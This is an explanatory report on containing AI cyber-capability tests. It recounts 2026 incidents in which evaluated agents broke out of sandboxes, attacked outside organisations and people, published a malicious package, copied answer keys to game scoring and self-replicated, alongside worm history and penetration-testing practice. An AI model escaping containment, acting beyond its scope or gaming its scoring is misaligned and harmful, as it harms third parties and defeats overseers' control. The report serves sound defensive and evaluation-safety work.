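# Security practices for testing dangerous AI capabilities, and the risk that a contained test does real damage

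## How a test of hacking ability works, and how it can cause harm

AI models can find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computers. Developers and governments want to know how good a model is at this before the public can use it, so they usually test it by letting it attack a target. This kind of test is called a capability evaluation, and it measures what an AI system can do at its best rather than what it does in ordinary use. The evaluator, meaning whoever builds or runs the test, may be the developer's own team, a contractor or a government institute. The attacker is normally an agent, which is an AI model that has tools and a goal and works through many steps without a person directing each one.

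To keep the attack inside the test, evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to prevent anything inside it from affecting anything outside. The sandbox is one part of containment, which includes every measure that keeps a test's effects inside the test. In 2026, agents reached real companies or people from inside tests run by the developer OpenAI, by a contractor working for its rival Anthropic, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

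### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

The large developers have tied their release decisions to tests of this kind. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two thresholds that recur in these frameworks. One is a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out a whole attack with no human help. Crossing either threshold calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards, so developers have to test whether a model has crossed it. Governments also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its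 American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes also test models together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model.

Released models have safeguards that interfere with measuring their hacking ability. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate filter, called a cyber classifier, detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests or actions. Evaluators often weaken the refusals, switch off the classifier, or do both. In its July test, OpenAI used models with "reduced cyber refusals". The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

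The case for doing this is that neither safeguard stops everyone who may one day have the ability. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the classifier, which stays on the developer's servers, and can train away the refusals. Later users may not need to steal anything, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In 2025, AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI would not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

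Even with safeguards off, a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Leaving a classifier running during the test would lower the measured figure by an unknown amount.

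Removing safeguards for a test also removes protections that would restrain an agent that strays outside it. In preliminary experiments after its July incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and tooling of its commercial coding product could cut a model's tendency to compromise systems outside the test to under 1% of the earlier level. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The argument for testing without safeguards still holds, but such tests rely entirely on containment to prevent harm. Anthropic accepts this, calling the practice safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, again afterwards, and again close to release. Evaluators therefore test the least restrained version first, when they know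 least about the model.

### One run, from prompt to logs

The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, in which the attacker must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A run begins when the evaluator starts a fresh sandbox and puts the agent's tools in it. In OpenAI's research environment, these included a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Packages normally come from the internet, so installing them puts containment in question. OpenAI supplied the packages through an internal service so that the agent had no direct contact with public sites. But the agent could reach the service, and the service could reach the internet. Evaluators have to count this as outbound access, which means any route, direct or through another service, by which a test environment can reach the internet. *Cyber-Capable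 AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) advises evaluators to list all such routes and try them before the run.

The model is then given a prompt. Anthropic's prompt describes a fictional scenario, tells the model that a secret lies on another machine in the network, and leaves the method open. The prompt is also where the scope is set, meaning the systems and methods a tester may use and, by implication, those that are forbidden. An out-of-scope action is one the agent takes against a system or person outside that scope. AISI gives each of its hacking tasks a scope and a set of rules, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, but none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope. A prompt can also encourage the agent to persist. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's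 prompt as saying "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". This instruction is sensible for finding out the best a model can do, but it is risky if the agent has a way out of the test environment.

The agent then issues a command, the sandbox runs it, and the agent reads the output and picks the next command, without anyone approving the steps. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. The network controls around the sandbox have to work for the whole run, because they separate the target from every other machine the agent might find.

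The target may be a single vulnerable machine or a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. Evaluators are under pressure to make it realistic. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says public benchmarks are saturated and wants tests in environments that resemble real production systems. Slater also reports that models have tried to get out of their sandboxes using keys available to them. Realism also makes containment harder. Anthropic points out that test networks commonly include realistic details, so an agent that encounters a realistic-looking company has no clear evidence that it has left the test.

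Scoring is the simplest part of the test. A program checks whether the agent has submitted the right flag. A range can use the same kind of check. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the agent had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A check like this is easy to run and objective, but it doesn't examine how the agent got the result. Containment at this step means keeping the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach.

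A test leaves a transcript of the agent's reasoning, commands and results, along with records of network traffic. These logs help contain the agent only if somebody reads them in time. In July, Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, some of them months old, and it later disclosed that this search had missed a fourth. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), general security monitoring raised the alarm at the institute because it had not built anything to monitor the evaluation itself as it ran.

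### Reward hacking and the impossible task

Because the score depends only on the flag, an agent can succeed through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as stealing the answers. OpenAI gives an example from training that harmed no outsiders. An agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It was supposed only to feed inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs, but it gained access to where the hidden copy was kept, copied the reference answer and submitted that. The answer matched, so the training process rewarded the agent, making it more likely to search its surroundings for ways around future tasks.

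Hard tasks encourage cheating because a persistent agent whose honest attempts have all failed has nothing else left to try. OpenAI's figures fit this account. ExploitGym, the benchmark it was running in July, had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI's agents had improvised a message board to trade help, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Models were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work. AISI saw something similar in a task that its staff had made impossible by misconfiguring it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

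Impossible tasks do not explain all cheating. In AISI's own incident, some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The possible damage may still grow, because a stronger model can do more with each attempt. To study the problem, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. The company's Claude Mythos 5 model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how closely this set-up resembles real conditions. Even so, it seems that every evaluator should state the scope clearly but not rely on models to stay within it.

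### Four routes to harm

An agent may break through a barrier meant to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had warnings that this barrier was weak. Agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but from the next day agents got out through a different flaw. Developers can't repair flaws they don't know about, so the defence against this kind of failure is a further barrier that does not depend on the first.

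Sometimes the test environment was never closed off from the internet. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but the machines, which belonged to the contractor's test environment, were online. An agent needs no skill in escaping to get out of such an environment, and checking for outside connections before the first run would probably have caught the error. Even a careful evaluator can easily make this kind of mistake. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published in October, announced tighter control of internet access after the institute's own incident. Two months later, AISI disclosed that a configuration error in Zero Energy had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*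 that the internet was off this time. The error made the exercise easier than planned but hurt nobody, which is roughly what good containment should achieve. People will keep misconfiguring test networks, and the aim is for their mistakes to spoil a measurement without doing any other damage.

Testers may also give agents internet access deliberately. AISI did this so that its agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and in 10 of 122 runs agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

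The last danger is that someone steals or leaks something the test uses or produces, such as an unguarded model or a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators with special versions of a model can hope to find more than attackers do, but only safely if nobody steals those versions. In 2024 experts already believed that determined states could take the weights of leading models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exploitable and previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. Until the software's maker repairs such a flaw, the transcript of the run that found it gives instructions for attacking everyone who uses the software, so evaluators also need to protect the logs they keep for containment. An agent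 can also cause a leak itself. During one test, an Anthropic model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the worst case, somebody builds a leaked exploit into a worm, malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer without human help or control.

### Why the precautions of 2024 may fail now

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The newer model's median cost was $168. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the testing company Irregular, found that the older model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

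Models have become much better at hacking since 2024. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A sandbox from that period could have many small faults and still contain an agent, because the agent could not find or use them. Evaluators who kept the same design were relying on models being bad at hacking, even as their own tests showed them improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that benchmark results and expert assessments already gave reason to expect that models without safeguards could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If so, evaluators should use their latest test scores to decide how strong the next sandbox must be.

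In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The range had no human defenders. That caveat gives some reassurance to a company whose staff watch its network around the clock, but much less to an evaluator whose sandbox, like AISI's in July, has nobody watching it while the agent works.

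## WannaCry and the Morris worm: what self-spreading malware teaches testers

A worm is the extreme case of an escaped test tool because it keeps spreading without further action by its maker. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread damage on the internet. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal judgment in his criminal case, he wanted to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate by exploiting flaws he had found.

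### A demonstration on other people's computers

Morris meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time for anyone to notice. He foresaw that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked for an existing copy before adding another. But he worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. A computer that had reported a copy 70 times would therefore have about ten extra copies, each trying to spread to more machines.

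Morris had weakened the worm's check for existing copies so that nobody else could use it to stop the worm. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. He also counted on shutdowns to clear out old copies, but people typically shut their machines down only once every week or two, and the copies piled up much faster than that.

Machines around the country crashed or stopped responding, including some at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

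Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 combines a guess that about 60,000 computers were connected to the internet with a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The judges gave a range of costs per site but did not give a total.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. The judges held that it only had to prove he intentionally accessed computers without authorisation. Testing the worm on a few isolated machines would probably have shown the copies accumulating, and he could have switched those machines off.

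### WannaCry, from the leak to the domain

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, traces WannaCry to exploits developed by America's National Security Agency. The agency had kept them secret, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch, a software update that repairs the flaw, in March. The British health service's IT body, NHS Digital, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it.

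On 12 May, attackers apparently raising money for North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that used the leaked exploit. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread without any click or other mistake by the victim, and it infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours.

The National Health Service (NHS) was not WannaCry's specific target, but the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that 34 of those trusts were locked out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 GP practices.

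NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,000. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. When the auditors reported, the NHS had not yet worked out the cost of the disruption. Halstead and Righetti cite two later estimates, one of £5.9 million for hospitals and specialist clinics alone and one of £92 million from the health department.

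Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Warnings had gone out, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. It had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. NHS England's emergency team received the first notification at 1:06 pm, but officials did not decide until 6:45 pm that NHS England would lead the response. Many local organisations could not email the national bodies, so staff used their own phones and WhatsApp.

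Registering a web domain stopped most of WannaCry's damage. Before encrypting anything, the malware tried to contact a gibberish domain, and it went ahead only if it found no live page there. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the domain for a small fee, and copies that could reach it no longer encrypted the computers they were on. His employer, the security company Kryptos Logic, claims that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

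The attackers' reason for including the check is unknown. Hutchins proposed at the time that it was meant to detect an analysis sandbox. Researchers often study malware in isolated environments that answer every web request with a fake reply, so that the malware behaves as it would online. An unregistered domain gives no reply on the real internet, so a reply would be a sign that a researcher was watching, and the malware could shut down to avoid revealing much. If this is right, registering the domain made every computer that could reach it look like a sandbox.

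This is only a hypothesis, and Halstead and Righetti call the reason unclear. They suggest the attackers may have wanted some control over the spread. They also report that flaws in the code led Hutchins to think WannaCry got out slightly earlier than its makers intended, which might explain an unfinished feature. If he is right, the worm that shut down parts of the NHS was released by accident.

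### What a delay costs

If every infected computer goes on infecting others at a steady rate, the number infected after a time t is

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time. For WannaCry, before Hutchins registered the domain, T was around 1.2 hours. The table compares it with an invented slow worm that doubles once a day. Both start with 100 infected computers.

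| | Infected after one hour | Infected after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Slow worm (T = 24 hours) | 103 | 800 |
| Fast worm (T = 1.2 hours) | 178 | about 10^20 |

A team that acts within an hour can manage the cleanup in both cases. If it takes three days to act against the slow worm, it has 700 more computers to clean, which is unpleasant but possible. The three-day figure for the fast worm is higher than the number of computers in the world, about two billion, so it can't be a real count. It means only that the worm will have finished spreading long before the team acts.

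A worm's growth during a delay depends on the delay divided by the worm's doubling time. NHS England took 5 hours and 39 minutes from the first notification to settle who was in charge. In that time, the slow worm would grow by about 18%. A worm spreading unchecked at WannaCry's rate would double 4.7 times, growing 26-fold.

The formula stops holding well before three days. About 400 million computers would have been vulnerable to WannaCry if nobody had installed the patch, and the fast worm in the table would pass that number after about 26 hours. Growth slows before then because more attempts hit computers that already have the worm. The usual S-shaped model accounts for this by multiplying the growth rate by 1 − N/K, where K is the number of vulnerable computers, so the rate is halved once half of them are infected. Defenders also reduce K by patching and disconnecting machines. By the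 evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44% of GP practices had applied the necessary patches.

The doubling time may not hold at the start either. Using it to work backwards from 230,000 infections after seven hours gives about 4,000 infected computers at release. Either WannaCry began on thousands of machines at once or it spread faster at first than the doubling time suggests.

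Some worms don't grow exponentially. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto test of an AI-driven worm that spread roughly linearly at first. It took about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines, partly because the model had to reason through each target. That pace would give defenders much longer to respond, though the researchers expect it to quicken as models and hardware improve. But the network may have been too small to show exponential growth. Halstead and Righetti mention a laboratory test on 50 machines in which even WannaCry did not spread exponentially.

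### Four lessons for people who test attack tools

Self-spreading malware can sometimes be stopped after its release, but stopping it does not undo the effects it has already had. Morris knew how to kill his worm but couldn't get the instructions to the people who needed them. With WannaCry, registering one cheap domain halted most of the damage within hours. But this did not decrypt files the worm had already encrypted, and two hospitals were still turning emergency patients away four days later. Between 15 May and mid-September, health officials found another 92 organisations with systems trying to contact the domain, though some of that traffic may have come from security work. Similarly, an Anthropic model published a malicious package during a test that ran on 15 outside systems, and deleting the package could not undo that.

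Malware with no particular target can hit bystanders, as WannaCry did when it infected NHS computers. Designing malware for a specific target offers only limited protection. In June 2017, Russia used the same leaked exploits in NotPetya, a worm designed to limit its damage to Ukraine. It reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in the firm's Ukrainian operation, and it also harmed companies in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did about $10 billion of damage, perhaps more than any other cyberattack, and a substantial part of that may have been accidental. Evaluators therefore need a barrier around the target even when the code is designed to attack only that target.

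A stolen tool can do as much harm as one released on purpose. The National Security Agency never meant anyone else to have its exploits, but WannaCry used one of them and disrupted hospitals. Victims could have installed Microsoft's patch, which came out a month before the leak, but no patch exists for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Evaluators who find such a flaw can reduce the danger by reporting it quickly, but they have to guard the exploit until people install the patch.

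The last lesson is that a way to stop a test must exist before the test starts. Morris deliberately made his worm hard to kill. WannaCry happened to contain a kill switch, which Hutchins found by chance, but it worked only on computers that could reach a particular domain. Some network operators blocked that domain, perhaps because they took it for part of the attack, and WannaCry went on encrypting files on their computers. A well-sealed test network would also block a stop signal sent over the internet. It would be safer to let the program run only while it receives a permission signal, so that a broken connection halts the test. Someone also needs the authority to stop the test. During the WannaCry attack, the NHS spent most of an afternoon sorting out who had authority to act.

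### Where the comparison breaks down

None of the 2026 test incidents was a self-copying epidemic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes agents that might "swarm" out of their test environments, but if the evaluator started every agent, the swarm is not a worm and the growth formula does not apply. If AISI had run its July test twice as many times, it would probably have seen about twice as many out-of-scope actions.

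Stopping an agent is also easier, as long as somebody notices it. A leading commercial model normally runs on its developer's servers, and the agent can't do anything more once the evaluator ends the run. It usually can't copy its own model to another machine either. When the research group Palisade tested whether agents could copy themselves, it found that models such as Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers had those agents install Qwen, an open-weight model, on the target machine instead. An agent that can install a working model on another machine is much closer to a worm. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that shutting down one infected computer would then no longer be enough.

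The old worms were also easier to stop in one respect. WannaCry used a fixed set of methods, so a patch or a firewall rule could block it. After OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its agents had used, agents found another within days. Agents' escapes have so far been small and unpredictable, unlike the large, uniform outbreaks of traditional worms. The lessons about release, theft and stopping still apply to agents, but the arithmetic of how worms spread will apply only if agents start to copy themselves.

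### GovAI's estimate of the risk

A leak from a test could still give somebody else the exploit they need to build a worm. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled many more people to build what they call elite exploits. These work remotely against software on more than 10 million systems, need no action by the victim and give the attacker at least an administrator's powers. Halstead and Righetti regard building one as by far the hardest part of making a worm like WannaCry.

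History gives some support to this, since plenty of people seem to have been willing to release worms when they could. Individual hackers regularly did so until about 2005, when better security put most such attacks out of their reach. In the dataset used in the paper, the only major worm attacks since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which followed the leak of ready-made elite exploits.

The risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, the authors estimate the probability that its members could launch a data-destroying worm in the coming year, and the probability that at least one of them would do so if able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

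P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the classes. Multiplying P by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage. The authors work this out twice, without and with the new AI ability, and subtract the first result from the second.

In a hypothetical example with only two classes, one has a 10% chance of attacking and the other has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion. If AI raises the two chances to 30% and 40%, the combined chance rises to 58% and the expected damage to $5.8 billion, an increase of $3 billion.

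The actual estimate assumes that a study has found that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that the AI model is freely downloadable and has no safeguards. The estimate is then roughly $1–10 billion a year in added damage from the first major attack. Cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments also estimated the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the same assumption.

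The damage figures are the least reliable part of the analysis. The paper estimates that WannaCry cost $1–4 billion, but the lower figure is scaled up from the cost to English hospitals and is given with little confidence. One method for estimating the damage from a worst-case worm applies the doubling formula to WannaCry without its kill switch, which gives $3.9 trillion after 13 more hours. The paper rejects that number because defenders would respond, the spread would slow, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when further computers fail. It settles on something in the order of $100 billion, which is more a judgement than a calculation.

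The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round, eight of them experts, and 17 in the second, four of them experts. The experts were recruited because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms and how capable criminal groups are. The model also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. The results are intended as orders of magnitude, and that seems right. They are good enough to show that the ability is worth testing for, but not to estimate the value of a particular safeguard.

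The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the authors now think those dates look too late. They judged that the threshold had still not been crossed when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a model that capable without strong safeguards. But evaluators work with such models before release, and an exploit leaked from their tests would make several classes of attacker more capable at once, as the Shadow Brokers leak did in 2017.

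### Building AI-driven worms in the laboratory

The GovAI model covers worms that people build with AI's help and that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Researchers have since built worms in which an AI model chooses the attack while the worm spreads. These researchers face Morris's problem, because they need the program to spread but must keep it from spreading beyond the laboratory.

Guan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how they did this. Their worm ran only inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. The agent changed its own code several times after an attack or a copying attempt failed. They concluded that no protection inside a virtual machine could count as a barrier, since the agent might control it. They placed every safeguard outside, in the system that ran the virtual machines or in services supporting it.

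The setup had four layers. The outer system blocked all network traffic from the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it. When the agent tried to download software, a separate service supplied stored copies and made the internet appear available. A third barrier stopped the laboratory's own servers, including that download service, from reaching the outside. OpenAI's package service lacked an effective version of this barrier in July.

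The fourth layer was a cryptographic check that kept the Toronto worm from starting by accident outside the sandbox. Hutchins hypothesized that WannaCry was built to stop when it seemed to be in a sandbox, and if he was right, the Toronto worm had the opposite rule. Automatic monitoring checked the containment rules and restored them if anything disturbed them.

The researchers also limited the worm itself, giving it no means of hiding its activity and avoiding changes that would only have made it stealthier. Before publishing, they consulted their university and several Canadian government bodies. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says those they told included national science, security and defence bodies. They withheld parts of the method and have kept the code within the team while the university works out how to give vetted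 researchers access.

Critics mostly questioned how far such a worm would get outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University calls it a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment". Every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences, as the worm's makers acknowledge. Agee adds that even basic monitoring could have spotted some of the worm's activity. That is a fair point about the threat, but the worm was conspicuous partly because its makers chose not to hide it, as a precaution. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University, not the Hutchins who stopped WannaCry, says the claim that the worm could target almost any device is "technically correct and emotionally misleading".

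*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed, and points out that patching and segmenting networks would still block its routes. In *A new AI powered computer worm*, Goldman (2026) quotes McGraw, who thinks security professionals already know the remedy and that the difficulty is paying for it. David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave feedback on the manuscript but had no direct part in the study, was more alarmed. He told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

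Other papers describe similar precautions more briefly. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes tests run only on the team's own systems, on an isolated private network with no real users' data. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that the team used its own accounts and agents and told the makers of the affected software before publishing. The paper does not name the products. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of whether agents would copy themselves, reports an isolated cloud environment.

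Palisade Research also kept its experiment in an isolated environment, but its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), links to the source code, whereas the Toronto team withheld theirs. Critics of the study would probably see little danger in publishing the code. O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, points out that malware has copied itself for decades and that the researchers had planted the weaknesses. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI getting out of control. But such criminals could use the published code, and Palisade can't take it back if models later become good enough to make it dangerous.

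None of these critics faulted the containment, but outsiders have little evidence about it beyond each team's own description. Guan and colleagues say that their precautions were sufficient this time but that more capable models will need further layers of protection. They recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment of such experiments separately from the science, and that every experiment meet minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut it down.

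## How penetration testers and malware laboratories already limit harm

The minimum requirements that the Toronto team wants for worm experiments could build on existing practices. Penetration testers break into real organisations' computers with the owner's permission, and malware researchers have run live samples in laboratories for more than twenty years. Both groups have written down how they try to avoid harming others.

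### What goes into the rules of engagement

In a penetration test, people attack a system as a real intruder would, often while its owner is using it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out the procedure recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and nobody touches the target during planning. The guide's lists of tools are dated, but its advice on planning is still sound.

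During planning, the leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign a document called the rules of engagement. It lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database the client can't risk losing. It also lists forbidden methods, such as creating or changing files, in wording that "leaves no room for interpretation". Testers who are unsure whether something is allowed ask a named contact at the client.

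Testers need permission from whoever owns the system. If part of the client's network runs on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Before starting, testers also look up who controls each public internet address on the client's list, in case one belongs to someone else. The agents in Anthropic's incidents had no such list to check.

The rules also define an incident, list whom to call, and state when testing must stop and how it may resume. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers stop after an incident and wait for approval to resume, though in many cases they need to stop work only on the affected systems. A team can also plan to stop just before a step that would cause damage. The client's security staff may receive the addresses of the testers' machines so they can tell the test from a real attack that occurs at the same time.

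Testers log every command with the time, the tool and the machine they used, which also protects them if the client blames them for an unrelated fault. They encrypt the data they collect, because a record of a client's weaknesses would be very useful to a criminal, and they erase it when nobody needs it any more. Some clients bar outside testers from the data after the final report, so their own staff should check that it has been erased. In the report, testers recommend a repair for each weakness. They should also look for root causes, such as slow patching, that would otherwise produce the same weaknesses again.

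Penetration tests can still do damage despite these precautions. Scarfone and colleagues say that experienced testers can reduce the risk but never remove it, and suggest that one test a year may be enough, given the cost and possible impact. AI evaluators run far more tests than that, so a risk per test that a client might sensibly accept once a year can be unacceptable for them. Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 runs. If each run had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of harming an outsider, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one such accident would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^141,006, or about 76%.

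### A three-month break-in by invitation

In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a test that took about three months. An organisation that runs critical infrastructure asked CISA's red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, to break into its network. Some of the organisation's own people, known as trusted agents, stayed in contact with the team throughout.

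The team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people but gained no access. It then found a hidden page on a web server that let it run commands on that server. The page was probably left over from an earlier programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws, and the organisation's defenders did not know it existed. An authorised security test had therefore left a way in for anyone who found the page, which is a good reason for the rules of a test to require cleanup.

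The red team entered through the page but immediately reported it to the trusted agents, and CISA sent the organisation a formal warning. The warning prompted the defenders to start looking for intruders, and over several weeks they cut the team's access back to four machines. A real attacker would have kept quiet, but CISA accepted a less realistic test because a criminal could have used the same page.

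The trusted agents also controlled the scope. They told the team which parts of the network held sensitive systems, and the team consulted them when it wanted further targets. When the defenders found the team on an important management server, the trusted agents told the defenders that the activity was part of the test, a step known as deconfliction. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut that server down, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline. A test can therefore do harm through the defenders' response, much as WannaCry disrupted NHS trusts it never infected.

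Later the team triggered 13 events to test the organisation's response. It copied out a gigabyte of mock data instead of real records, and its simulated ransomware did not encrypt anything. Two of the nine users who saw the ransomware reported it.

In one part of the test, the team could not be certain where its software had ended up. It broke into administrators' workstations in the hope that somebody would unknowingly move one to a more sensitive network, from which it would contact the team. The team tracked the machines for several weeks and then lost access to them. As far as the team knows, they either never moved or could no longer make contact after they did. The trusted agents had chosen these workstations as targets, so the team stayed within its scope, but it is hard to get written consent from the owner of every network that a workstation might join.

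### Running live malware in a laboratory

Malware researchers can't ask permission in the same way, because anyone online could be a victim, so they depend much more on containment. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe in *GQ* six years of running a "farm" of deliberately infected computers.

GQ kept the infected machines on one network and the equipment that controlled them on another, with a gateway between them and the internet. The infected machines could not reach one another unless the researchers allowed it. A separate server determined whether to let each connection through, slow it down, block it, redirect it or change its contents.

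The researchers first ran each new sample with all outside contact blocked. They diverted its traffic to a "sink", a server that accepts anything but gives no meaningful reply, and watched what the malware tried to do. They then ran it again, allowing only the traffic it needed to work, usually its requests for instructions from its operators. Afterwards they restored the machine from a clean image (a stored copy of an uninfected disk), which took about six minutes on a physical computer.

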